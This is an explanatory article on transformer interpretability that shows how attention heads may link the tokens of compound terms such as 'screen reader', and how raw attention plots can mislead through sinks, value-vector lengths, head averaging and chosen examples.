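# How attention heads link the tokens of a compound term, and how to read attention plots

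## Tokens, attention heads and attention plots

Given some text, a language model computes the probability of each possible next piece. Almost all large language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. A transformer receives text as tokens from a fixed list, each a whole word or a piece of one. The term "screen reader" (software that reads the contents of a screen aloud, mostly for blind users) arrives as two tokens, and nothing in the input marks them as belonging together.

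The tokens "screen" and "reader" form a single term whose meaning is not obvious from its parts: a screen reader is software, not a person who reads screens. A model that uses the term correctly must combine the two tokens at some point in its computation. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, and they are usually illustrated with attention plots, which show how strongly each token draws on the others. A thick line from "reader" back to "screen" is not enough to show that the model has recognized the term. That conclusion takes several steps, and the plot supports only some of them.

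### From text to tokens

A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens before the model runs. Most tokenizers use some version of byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts with a vocabulary of single characters or bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 entries, according to Hugging Face's documentation.

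A tokenizer gives common strings their own entries and splits rare ones into pieces, regardless of meaning. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* (2025) gives the example of "doing", which might be one token, while the spelling "doin" might become "do" + "in", so that a model may have to learn to recompose the word. The splits also differ between models. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* counts the tokens in one Russian sentence as 28 for GPT-4, 14 for GPT-5 and 27 for Claude. So a term's token count means little without the name of the tokenizer.

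Models do not seem to fully undo the splitting of words into tokens. Haslett, Chan and Hsiao's *Large Language Model Tokens are Psychologically Salient*, a study of 17 languages, found that GPT-4o and Llama 3 overestimate the similarity of words that happen to share a token.

### Split words and open compounds

A split word is one word that the tokenizer divides, such as "interpret" + "ability". *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* gives the example of "cardinals", which is split into "card" + "inals". "Card" has the wrong meaning and "inals" is not a word, so the model has to learn that the pair stands for one thing. Researchers call this step detokenization. An open compound is a term that people write as separate words, such as "screen reader", "alt text" or "hot dog".

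Most of the evidence on mechanism comes from split words, and it is unclear how far it applies to open compounds such as "screen reader". "Inals" is almost useless until the model connects it to "card", but "reader" is already a word. A model could continue many sentences about screen readers tolerably well from "reader" and some vague information about "screen", without forming anything specific to the term. Joining the pieces of a split word looks more like recovering a spelling than like forming the meaning that the words of an open compound have only as a pair.

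The GPT-2 tokenizer, whose code appears in the open-source library Texar, first cuts text into chunks, roughly one word each with the space before it, and then applies its learned merges within each chunk. No merge can cross from one chunk into the next, so "screen reader" takes at least two GPT-2 tokens, and exactly two if each word has its own vocabulary entry. Both words have entries in the vocabulary of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Neuronpedia, a public site for inspecting the internals of language models, shows " screen" and " reader" on separate pages for that model. Gemma should therefore receive the phrase as " screen" + " reader". The same split is likely for Pythia, the family of open models in the published "screen reader" studies, since Neuronpedia displays "screen" in running text as one Pythia token and also has an entry for "reader". These splits are inferred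 from rules and vocabularies rather than taken from printed output, but anyone with the tokenizer can check them quickly.

The space inside the quotation marks is part of the token. Gemma's vocabulary has separate entries for " reader", "reader", " Reader", "Reader" and " READER", and the tokenizer does not link them. So "Screen reader" at the start of a sentence begins with a different token than "screen reader" does in "a screen reader".

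### Layers, heads and MLPs

Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers from a lookup table. At this point " reader" has the same vector in every text, apart from any information about its position. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, typically 12 to 96 but more in some models (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*).

A layer has two main parts, a group of attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, which some papers call a feed-forward network, or FFN). Each part reads the running vector at a position and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and later layers read from it what earlier layers wrote. Whatever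 a layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it. The vector at " reader" can therefore hold the original word along with information about "screen" and the rest of the sentence, in different directions of the same space.

Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. An MLP applies the same weights at every position, but it processes each position separately. If no head has moved information about "screen" to the position of " reader", the MLP there cannot use that information.

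An MLP consists of two matrices with a non-linear function between them. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common interpretation of the MLP as a kind of memory, in which the first matrix detects patterns in the incoming vector and the second adds a stored vector for each detected pattern. On that interpretation, once a signal from "screen" has arrived at " reader", the MLP there could respond to the combination of the two and add information that belongs to the whole term. The architecture permits this but does not guarantee that a particular model does it for a particular term.

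### The attention formula

For one head, let xᵢ be the vector at the position doing the attending and xⱼ the vector at a position that it may attend to. In the notation of Jurafsky and Martin, slightly simplified, the head computes:

```
query, key, value:   qᵢ = xᵢ W_Q     kⱼ = xⱼ W_K     vⱼ = xⱼ W_V

scaled score:        s(i, j) = (qᵢ · kⱼ) / √d

softmax:             α(i, j) = exp(s(i, j)) / [sum over all m ≤ i of exp(s(i, m))]

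weighted sum:        output(i) = sum over all j ≤ i of α(i, j) vⱼ
```

The head learned the three matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V in training. They differ from head to head but stay the same for every text. The head compares the query, which represents the attending position, with the key, which represents a candidate position. Their dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, is large when they match in the way this head has learned to detect. The d under the root is the number of entries in each query and key vector (64 in the original transformer, whose residual stream had 512 numbers). Dividing by the root of d keeps the scores from growing large enough to cause numerical trouble in training.

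Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, positive numbers that sum to one. The last line multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results. The matrix W_O converts this sum back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds the converted vector to the stream at position i.

A head's queries and keys determine which tokens it reads from, while its values and output matrix determine what information it moves. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two operations are completely separable, and researchers can study the matrices behind each without running any text through the model. An attention plot displays only α, the weights computed from the queries and keys. A large weight on " screen" means that the head multiplies the value vector from " screen" by a large number. The weight doesn't show what that vector contains or how long it is, which is why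 some plots weight the pattern by the size of the value vectors.

### A worked example

With the start token that many models place before any text, "The screen reader" becomes a sequence of four positions. In this example, which uses invented numbers, one head at the position of " reader" computes scaled scores of 2, 0, 3 and 1. A real head performs the same arithmetic.

| Position that " reader" attends to | Scaled score | exp(score) | Attention weight |
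|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 2 | 7.39 | 0.24 |
| "The" | 0 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| " screen" | 3 | 20.09 | 0.64 |
| " reader" | 1 | 2.72 | 0.09 |
| Total | | 31.19 | 1.00 |

The head's output at " reader" is then 0.24 times the value vector of the start token, plus 0.03 times that of "The", plus 0.64 times that of " screen", plus 0.09 times that of " reader" itself.

The weights depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 10 to all four scores would leave every weight unchanged, while adding 1 to a single token's score multiplies its weight relative to any other token's by about 2.7. The weights also always sum to 1, so removing a token raises the weights of the others. If the text were just "The reader" and the remaining scores stayed the same, the start token would get 0.67, nearly triple its previous weight, " reader" would get 0.24 and "The" would get 0.09. Because of this fixed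 total, a head cannot attend to nothing, which is part of the background to attention sinks, positions that collect large weights regardless of the text.

### Heat maps and line plots

The four weights make up one row of the head's attention pattern. The full pattern has a row for each token, and a heat map shows it as a grid with a darker or brighter cell for a larger weight. Here is the whole grid for the example, with the first three rows also invented:

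| Attending token ↓ / attended token → | start | "The" | " screen" | " reader" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1.00 | – | – | – |
| "The" | 0.85 | 0.15 | – | – |
| " screen" | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | – |
| " reader" | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.09 |

Rows are the attending tokens (the queries) and columns are the tokens they attend to (the keys), which is also how Jurafsky and Martin lay out the scores. The row for " reader" shows which tokens it attends to, and the column for " reader" shows which tokens attend to it. Each row sums to one, but columns need not, and the start token's column here adds up to 2.79.

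Not every plot uses this orientation, and some have no axis labels. For a left-to-right model, you can tell the orientation from the blank half of the grid. If the first token is at the top left, blank cells at the upper right mean that the rows are the attending tokens, and blank cells at the lower left mean that the columns are.

A line plot shows the same numbers as lines between tokens, often running between two copies of the sentence. The row for " reader" becomes four lines from that token: a heavy one to " screen", a lighter one to the start token, a faint one to " reader" itself and a barely visible one to "The". Interactive viewers usually draw the lines for one token at a time. In HeadVis, a tool from Anthropic that Neuronpedia now offers for 37 models, hovering over a token draws lines back to the tokens it attends to.

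Either kind of plot usually covers one head and one text. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, which gives 144 attention patterns for every sentence, so any single plot in a paper is one the researchers chose to show.

### Why the information gathers at the last token

The blank cells come from the causal mask. A model that learns to predict the next token must not have access to that token when predicting it. In every head of every layer, the mask therefore sets the score for each later position to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of exactly zero.

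In "the screen reader" and "the screen flickered", the vectors at " screen" are the same in every layer, because later tokens cannot affect them. The vector at " screen" may contain a guess that "reader" comes next, since the model predicts the next token at every position, but it cannot contain the fact that "reader" did come next. " reader", however, can attend to " screen" and take in whatever the head copies from there. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) points out the same limit with the sentence "Tim loves tea", where the model cannot copy "tea" back to the position of "Tim".

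The last token of a term is therefore the earliest place where a representation of the whole term can exist, and most researchers look for one there. Later tokens may also hold one, since they can read from both words as well. In a different task, Feng and Steinhardt (2023, *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*) found relevant information about a name both at the name's own token and at the token right after it.

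BERT, which Google released in 2018, and similar models have no causal mask. They learn by filling in hidden words in the middle of a text, so every position can attend in both directions and the heat map has no empty half. The token " screen" can attend to " reader" and vice versa, and the combined information may be stored at either word or across both. A BERT head that links the parts of a compound is evidence of what attention can learn, but it does not show where a left-to-right model would store the combined information.

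### Two senses of "binding"

Several authors call the linking of a term's tokens "binding". In this sense, binding is the transfer of information between the tokens so that the model can process them as a unit. Khanh-Dung Tran (2026), in *attention-binding-a11y* ("a11y" is short for "accessibility"), measures how attention heads "bind" terms such as "screen reader" and "alt text". Tran extends the work of Trisha Salas, who uses the term "compound binding".

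Much of the literature also uses the word "binding" for keeping track of which thing has which property. Given a green square and a blue circle, a model has to connect green with the square and not with the circle. Feng and Steinhardt studied this with short passages that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. They found that the models add a vector, which they call a binding ID, to the representation of each name and of the country that goes with it. When they swapped the binding IDs of the two countries, accuracy on the original question fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for one person and from 1.00 to 0.03 for the other. Swapping the binding IDs of the names as well brought it back to 0.97 and 0.99. Gur-Arieh and colleagues later showed that longer lists involve more than one mechanism. With 20 groups of entities in the text, a group's place in the list accounted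 for only about 20 percent of the model's behaviour in the middle of the list, and the model also relied on the identity of the entities themselves.

Facts of that kind hold only in the current text. Alice may live in Paris in one passage and in Bangkok in the next, so the model has to work out the connection each time. The fact that "screen reader" names a kind of software is stable across English texts, so training can store it in the weights. The two processes share a constraint, since in a left-to-right model information about a group of entities, like information about a compound term, collects at the last token. But a model can succeed at one and fail at the other. In "Ana uses a screen reader and Ben uses a magnifier", it might keep Ana and Ben apart without representing what a screen reader is, or represent the term correctly but assign the screen reader to Ben.

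## How to read an attention plot and what distorts it

A thick line from " reader" to " screen" can have several causes, most of which have little to do with the term. The head may attend to the previous token whatever it is. The value vector at " screen" may be so short that it adds almost nothing to the head's output, or by that layer it may hold information from elsewhere in the sentence. Faint lines can also mislead, because a small weight on a long value vector can supply most of a head's output. Each of these problems can be checked, though some checks need more than the plot. The start token is discussed first because it often takes more weight than the rest of the row combined.

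### The attention sink

In a heat map of a left-to-right model, the first column is often dark from top to bottom. The token in that column is usually an attention sink. In *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of over 200 studies, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a sink as a token that gets a great deal of weight but contributes very little. They report that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token gets the largest weight in 98 percent of heads. Sinks also form at punctuation and other tokens with little content, and in BERT at the special markers that open the input and separate its parts.

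One formal test for attention sinks adds up each column and flags any token whose total exceeds the average by some large factor. The average is 1 because every row sums to one. One study in the survey sets the factor at 1,000, which no token can reach in a text of fewer than 1,000 tokens, so you have to find the sink in a sentence-length plot by eye. You can look for a column that stays heavy in nearly every row, then check a second text to see whether the weight stays at the same position when the words change.

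Softmax is a large part of the reason, because it makes a head's attention weights sum to one, even when the head has nothing useful to attend to. During training, heads seem to learn to put their weight on a token that is always present and whose value vector shrinks to almost nothing, so the head's output is close to zero. Su and colleagues call this the no-op account (a no-op is an instruction that does nothing). In its favour, researchers have found unusually short value vectors at the sinks of BERT, vision transformers, Llama and OLMo, and sinks mostly disappear from models whose attention weights need not sum to one. The account does not explain how the value vectors come to shrink.

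Other accounts in the survey compete with this one or fill in what it leaves open:

- The causal mask favours the first token, because it is the only one that every later position can attend to. This accounts for where the sink forms.
- A few very large MLP weights give certain tokens enormous entries in the residual stream, and those entries push the query-key scores up. This accounts for the arithmetic, but nobody has worked out how training produces such weights.
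- During training, a head's high weight on the sink and the sink's short value vector may reinforce each other.
- The sink's contribution is nearly the same for every attending token and every text, so in effect the head adds a constant. When researchers gave GPT-2 an explicit constant of this kind to learn, no sink formed.
- Weight on the sink may stop the vectors at different positions from blending into one another over many layers.
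- The sink may be a fixed reference point around which the model arranges its other vectors. Su and colleagues consider the evidence for this one mostly correlational.

On any of these accounts, weight on the start token is poor evidence that the head has used what the token means, but the accounts differ on whether you can safely delete the column. If the sink contributes nothing, deleting the column loses nothing. If it contributes a constant, you lose only something that could not have distinguished "screen reader" from "screen flickered". But if the sink serves to limit mixing, the size of its weight is part of what the head does, and deleting the column hides it. For example, if a row has 0.98 on the start token, 0.015 on " screen" and 0.005 on everything else, dropping the start token and rescaling raises the weight on " screen" to 0.75. It is better to drop the column from the plot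 and print its weight beside each row.

A large sink weight is normal. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (Oskin, 2026), a single-author preprint, measured attention in all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on 2,048-token passages from four novels. About 60 percent of the weight went to sinks overall. The share was 84 percent in layer 2 and 35 to 39 percent in layers 0 and 13.

Oskin defines sinks broadly, though, including newlines and the first 64 positions of each stretch, because early tokens seem to steady the softmax whatever they are. Every token in a plot of a ten-word sentence would therefore count as a sink. Short prompts may show a head in an unusual state, and a simple precaution is to put a few dozen tokens of ordinary text before the sentence.

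### Weighting by the value vectors

Multiplying each weight by the length of its value vector deals with most sinks without any decision about what counts as one. Here is an invented row for " reader" in which the start token seems to dominate:

| Position | Attention weight | Length of value vector | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 7% |
| "The" | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
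| " screen" | 0.20 | 4 | 0.80 | 82% |
| " reader" | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.97 | about 100% |

The last column shows the value-weighted pattern. The token " screen" accounts for most of what the head adds in that pattern, even though it is a distant second in the raw plot.

*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) proposed a measure of this kind, called norm-based analysis (a norm is a vector's length). It measures the length of αf(x), where α is the attention weight and f(x) is the vector x after the value and output matrices have transformed it. This is slightly better than the plain value-weighted pattern, because the output matrix can stretch some value vectors and shrink others.

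The correction matters in real models because tokens that get little attention can have very long value vectors. Bricken and Pehlevan (2021), in *Attention Approximates Sparse Distributed Memory*, found this when they plotted 500,000 randomly chosen cases from each of two GPT-2 models. In their example, a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 20 adds twice as much to the output as a weight of 1.0 on a vector of length 1. They also trained a GPT-2 model whose value vectors all had the same length, and it did about as well as a normal one. This suggests that models don't need uneven lengths, although the ones people usually plot have them.

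The value-weighted pattern accounts for the length of each vector but not its direction. If a head gives equal weight to two value vectors of equal length that point in opposite directions, each gets a share of 50 percent in the pattern, even though they cancel and the output is zero. The pattern also doesn't show what information a vector carries. In the table, 82 percent of the summed length comes from the position of " screen", but the vector at that position could represent the word, its part of speech, or only the fact that some noun came before.

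### The head's usual weight at that distance

The example head in the previous section gave " screen" a weight of 0.64 from " reader". If the head gives an average weight of 0.60 to whatever token comes immediately before, 0.64 means very little. You can correct for this by running the head on plenty of ordinary text, averaging its weight at the same distance, and comparing 0.64 with that average.

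Weights are limited to between 0 and 1, so it helps to compare them as odds. Going from 0.60 to 0.64 raises the odds of " screen" against all the other positions from 1.5 to about 1.8, which corresponds to a score increase of 0.17. A second head averages 0.05 on the previous token but gives " screen" 0.30. Its line is less than half as thick, but its score increase is about 2.1, so the head with the fainter line responds far more strongly to something about this pair of words.

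Cowen-Breen, Brooks and colleagues (2023), in *Logion*, used a control of this type to test whether certain heads in a BERT model of premodern Greek track grammatical relations or just attend to nearby words. For each head, they measured how often its largest weight fell on the word a fixed number of positions away. They tried every distance up to ten in both directions and used the highest rate as the baseline. One head linked articles to their nouns 86 percent of the time, against a baseline of 54 percent for the word one position away. Another linked the particle *men* ("on the one hand") to its corresponding particle 95 percent of the time, against a baseline of 8 percent.

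The second result is much more convincing because the matching particle can come many words later. The two words in "screen reader" are always adjacent, so a head that responds to the term and a head that attends to the previous token will both put their largest weight on " screen". Only the size of that weight can distinguish the two heads, and it should be compared with the weight in other adjacent pairs, such as "green reader" or "screen door".

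Heads of the second type are common enough to make a search misleading. In Oskin's count, the previous token received only 8.1 percent of the weight that did not go to sinks, or roughly 3 percent of all weight. But it was the largest of the count's twelve kinds of target for 214 of the 1,024 heads. Anyone who searches a whole model for the heaviest line from " reader" to " screen" will mostly find heads from that group.

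The baseline should also match the plot in length. In "The screen reader", the token " reader" can attend to four positions, counting the start token and itself, so a head with no preference gives each 0.25. With a hundred positions, it would give each 0.01. In the row for the first word of a text, a large weight on the start token is ambiguous, because that token is both the sink and the previous token.

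### A position is more than its token

The labels along the edge of a plot show the input words, but after the first layer the vectors at those positions hold more information than the words themselves. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which the labels alone don't explain the plot.

One head in the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, attends mainly between names of places and people. In one text, it attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh" with a weight of 0.87, which nothing about the word "a" explains.

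They had already written 185 sentences to test the head, each listing five cities as "all cities in" some country, with one foreign city in the list. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others. This suggests that the head responds to places that don't belong together. The text with "Ivory Coast" was about a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned "chikumbuso", a Zambian nonprofit. An earlier head had attended from "a" to "chikumbuso" and written Zambia features into the vector at "a". A feature here is a direction in the vector that stands for a recognizable subject. The later head matched the Zambia features with the Ivory Coast features at "Ivory".

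To check this, Luger and colleagues replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia in the text, and the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With Lusaka, the Zambian capital, it was 0.10. Both results fit the explanation well. But when they tried the other 51 African countries, which should all be as out of place as Ivory Coast, the median weight was only 0.27. Something else must contribute to the original 0.87, and the researchers call their explanation partial.

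The same thing can happen with "screen reader". In "The blind customer's screen reader", the vector at " screen" may hold information about blindness by the middle layers, and a head that attends there may be copying that information and not information about the word itself. A missing line is also weak evidence. If an early head has already copied " screen" into the vector at " reader", a later word can receive information about both by attending to " reader" alone, so the later layer's plot will show no line to " screen". Treating a position as its token is safer in earlier layers.

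### Query-key feature attribution

An attention plot shows where a head attended, and query-key feature attribution partly explains why. Luger and colleagues used this method to find the Zambia feature. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) had described it the year before in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

It depends on a separate network, a sparse autoencoder or one of its relatives, which researchers train to rewrite a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few features from a very large set. The set behind the HeadVis study has 10 million. Since the attention score is a dot product of two transformed vectors, writing each vector as a sum turns the score into a sum over pairs:

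```
vector at position i:   xᵢ = [sum over features f of aᵢ(f) u(f)] + bias + error

attention score:        s(i, j) = sum over pairs (f, g) of
                                  aᵢ(f) aⱼ(g) · [u(f) W_Q · u(g) W_K] / √d
                                  + terms that involve the bias or the error
```

Here u(f) is the direction of feature f, and aᵢ(f) is how strongly the feature is present at position i. Each pair has one feature at the attending position and one at the attended position. Sorting the pairs by size gives a list of the matches that raised or lowered the score.

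An attention plot shows each weight as a single number, but a weight often has several causes. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that features for "Mary" at the last position matched a feature for "token after 'Mary'" at "Sue". Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle matched each other at the two positions. Names also tended to draw attention regardless of the attending token.

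Attention from " reader" to " screen" could break down in a similar way, into a general pull towards nouns and a specific match between "reader" features and "screen" features. A large specific match would be better evidence than any attention weight that the head links the two tokens as a compound term. It would still only help explain why the head attends to " screen", not what information it then moves.

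The method is limited by its need for a trained set of features for the model, because such sets never reconstruct the vectors perfectly. In a multiple-choice example, Kamath and colleagues could not trace where a "correct answer" feature came from because the unexplained remainder obscured the inputs. The method also explains scores but not weights, which depend on the scores at all the other positions too, so researchers still have to search by hand for whatever kept the head from attending elsewhere. A list of pairs for one text does not establish a general rule. For one head, Luger and colleagues found a cut-off only when they varied the input systematically.

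Many current models, including Mistral-7B and Llama 3.1, mark position by rotating the query and key vectors through an angle that depends on the token's position. That information is not in the residual stream, so it is not among the features. A head could attend to the previous token mainly because of the rotation, and a list of feature pairs would miss that unless the calculation also included the rotation.

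### Averages, merged words, colours and chosen examples

Many published plots average over all the heads in a layer. Suppose one head out of twelve gives " screen" a weight of 0.90 and the other eleven give it 0.02. The average is about 0.09, the same as if all twelve heads had given it 0.09. A reader therefore can't tell from the plot whether the layer has a head that might be worth studying or probably has none. Averaging over layers makes the plot even harder to interpret, because " screen" at layer 2 and " screen" at layer 20 are different vectors.

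A single head may not always be the right unit to examine. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a stand-in for an attention layer in which each feature could travel through any mixture of heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the stand-in usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They also found signs that some information is spread over heads in different layers. The work is preliminary, and they ask readers to treat it like remarks at a lab meeting. If it holds up, the transfer from " screen" to " reader" may be split among several heads, each with a modest line in the plot. It is therefore sensible to show the heads side by side and, if a total is needed, to add their outputs rather than their weights.

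Labels such as "previous-token head" also depend on how the categories are chosen. By Oskin's count, the median head in Mistral-7B puts only 23 percent of its attention weight outside the sinks on the kind of target it attends to most. Heads look much more specialised when the categories are broader.

Some plots show attention between words, although the model computes it between tokens. The usual rule, which Cowen-Breen and colleagues take from earlier work on BERT, is to add up the attention to a word's pieces and average the attention from them. Each row still sums to one, but the links between the pieces of a split word are hidden because they become part of the word's attention to itself. For example, "ability" might give 0.60 to "interpret", 0.10 to itself and 0.30 to the start token, while "interpret" gives 0.20 to itself and 0.80 to the start token. After merging, "interpretability"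 gives 0.45 to itself and 0.55 to the start token. Adding also favours long words, since a word split into four pieces collects four weights. The link between "screen" and "reader" stays visible because they are separate words, unless whoever made the plot treated the compound as one unit.

Colour scales often mislead readers. If the software sets the darkest shade to the largest value in each panel, a head whose largest weight is 0.08 looks like one whose largest weight is 0.80. If the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the start token holds 0.84, the weights of interest are nearly white. It is safer to read the numbers where they are available. Without them, a reader needs to know whether the panels share a scale before comparing them.

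The choice of example can also mislead. For almost any pair of tokens, at least one of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small will show a fairly heavy line. Readers therefore learn little from a plot of that head unless the paper also explains how the authors picked it and what it does on other text. Luger and colleagues re-examined a head that earlier work had described as selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions. In a broad sample of texts, none of those on which the head was most active was a multiple-choice question. Their best guess is that the head helps the model repeat earlier content by picking out what the model is about to mention, and that answering questions is one instance of this. Similarly, a "screen reader head" that someone finds by plotting only sentences about screen readers could turn out to have a broader function.

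### Attention rollout

All the plots so far cover one layer at a time, but information can take several steps, as it did from "chikumbuso" to "a" to "Ivory". Attention rollout, which *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) introduced, tries to follow such routes back to the input tokens. In the form that *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) gives for image models, it averages the heads of each layer, mixes the result half and half with the identity matrix, and multiplies the layers together:

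```
for each layer l:   A'(l) = 0.5 · (average of the heads' attention patterns) + 0.5 · I

rollout:            R = A'(L) · A'(L−1) · … · A'(1)
```

The identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, represents the residual stream. Without it, a token would appear to lose its own information at every layer.

Take the invented grid from the previous section and pretend that every layer has that same average pattern. The row for " reader" then develops like this:

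| Layers | start token | "The" | " screen" | " reader" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.015 | 0.32 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.99 | under 0.01 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |

After two layers the result looks reasonable, and " screen" gains a little from indirect routes. After twelve layers the start token has almost the entire share. The causal mask makes this hard to avoid, because the start token can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. Real layers differ from one another, so the drift is less regular, but a strong sink will speed it up. The formula does not account for the sink's value vector being close to zero.

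Rollout's other assumptions are about as strong. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) states the main one, that the identities of the input tokens combine linearly through the layers in proportion to the attention weights. Rollout leaves out value vectors, output matrices and MLPs, and it weights the attention and the residual stream equally in every layer, whatever their actual sizes. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026), which builds new scores on the method, specifies that its claims about information flow describe the rollout calculation, not how the hidden states actually change.

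The 2023 survey reports that rolled-out attention agrees better than raw attention with importance scores from gradients, which measure how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. Rollout also takes less computation than attention flow, a related method from the 2020 paper that treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and computes the largest flow from a token back to each input. Doubling the length of the text multiplies the computation by about sixteen for attention flow and four for rollout.

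Most of that support comes from models that classify a whole input and have no causal mask. *AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on generative models and found large artefacts at the last two patches of the image, possibly because of the mask. On a question-answering dataset, rollout reached an average precision of 23.1 in locating the relevant text, while the paper's own method reached 73.7. Researchers may not get the best results from a rival to their own method, but the gap is wide. For "screen reader" in a left-to-right model, rollout could suggest an indirect route worth checking, but it isn't a reliable measure of how much information " reader" has received from " screen".

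### What three viewers display

BertViz and CircuitsVis are open-source packages that draw attention patterns in a notebook for any text the user runs. HeadVis instead takes one head and shows what it does across a large sample of text.

| Tool | Main display | What else it offers |
|---|---|---|
| BertViz | Lines between two copies of a text, for chosen heads in one layer | A grid of small plots for every head in every layer; for some models, the numbers inside the query and key vectors |
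| CircuitsVis | Heat maps of several heads, which enlarge on selection | Will draw any table of numbers the user supplies, including a value-weighted pattern |
| HeadVis | Sample texts with each token coloured by the largest weight it gives; hovering shows where the weight goes | A scatter plot of all heads by a chosen measure; the tokens with the highest average attention; feature attributions |

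BertViz is the quickest way to see all the heads at once for one sentence, but it plots raw weights, including those on the attention sink. With CircuitsVis, users can correct for this themselves by multiplying the weights by the lengths of the value vectors before plotting. HeadVis is the only one of the three designed to show whether a pattern is typical of the head. It groups sample texts by the largest weight in each, so weak examples appear alongside strong ones.

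The version of HeadVis that Anthropic released leaves out two functions from the original study. Users cannot enter their own text or search for the heads that attend most strongly between two given tokens. Luger and colleagues used both functions to work out the "Ivory" case. Apart from a few stored examples, feature attributions also need a server and a trained set of features. A question about "screen reader" therefore requires two tools. BertViz or CircuitsVis can draw the attention in the sentence, and HeadVis, if it covers the model, can show what the same head does with other text.

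### A checklist for a "screen reader" plot

Suppose a plot of "The screen reader" shows the row from the value-weighting example, with 0.70 on the start token and 0.20 on " screen".

1. Make sure that the row belongs to the attending token, " reader", and that the plot shows one head, with unmerged tokens. Take 0.20 from the numbers and not from the shade.
2. Look at the start column in the other rows and in a second text. If it stays heavy, treat the start token as a sink, but write down the 0.70.
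3. Multiply by the lengths of the value vectors. " screen" goes from 20 percent to 82 percent.
4. Put the same opening text in front of "green reader", "screen door" and a few dozen other adjacent pairs. If the head averages 0.18 on the previous token, it is probably a previous-token head and the 0.20 is nothing special. If it averages 0.03, keep going.
5. Note the layer. In the first layer or two, " screen" is still mostly the word "screen". Later on, change the words before the term and see whether the weight on " screen" changes with them.
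6. Find out how many heads somebody searched before choosing this one, and look at the others in the same layer.
7. Describe only what is left. With an average of 0.03 in step 4, that would be: "In this head, ' reader' takes in more from the position of ' screen' than most words take in from the word before them."

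## Heads observed to link the pieces of a term

Studies of attention patterns have found two kinds of head that link the tokens of a term. A previous-token head attends from each token to the one immediately before it, so it links " reader" to " screen" as it would any other adjacent pair. A subword-merging head attends from the later pieces of a split word to the earlier ones and does little elsewhere. Nearly all the evidence for subword-merging heads comes from text in which something visible marks the pieces as joined, usually the lack of a space between them, and "screen reader" has no such mark.

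### Previous-token heads

Heads that attend to a fixed relative position were among the first that researchers described. Ferrando and colleagues trace them to 2018 and 2019 studies of BERT and translation encoders (the part of a translation model that reads the source sentence). In *Adaptively Sparse Transformers*, Correia, Niculae and Martins (2019) found three such heads in an English-to-German model whose average weight on the previous token had a median of 93.5 percent. The category also includes heads with much weaker preferences, such as those in Oskin's count for Mistral-7B.

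Raw weights can mislead, so Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, measured what each attended token contributes. Each new vector in the residual stream is a sum of incoming vectors, and they score each one by how close it comes to the sum:

```
proximity(z, y)  = max(‖y‖ − ‖z − y‖, 0)

importance(z, y) = proximity(z, y) / [sum of the proximities of all incoming vectors]
```

Here y is the sum, z is one of the incoming vectors, and ‖·‖ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. For example, the vectors (3, 0) and (0, 1) add up to (3, 1). Their proximities are 3 and 1, so their importances are 75 and 25 percent. A vector that points away from the sum gets zero. The measure therefore accounts for direction, unlike the value-weighted pattern.

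Ferrando and Voita count a head as a previous-token head if, in at least 70 percent of cases, more than half of its contribution comes from the previous token. Several heads in Llama 2-7B met this test on 1,000 sentences of general text, and almost all of them were by far the most important heads in their layers.

These heads do the same job whatever the text is about. Ferrando and Voita compared two sets of sentences in GPT-2 small. The first set had sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The second had versions with three different names. The previous-token heads were important in both sets, while the task-specific heads stood out only in the first.

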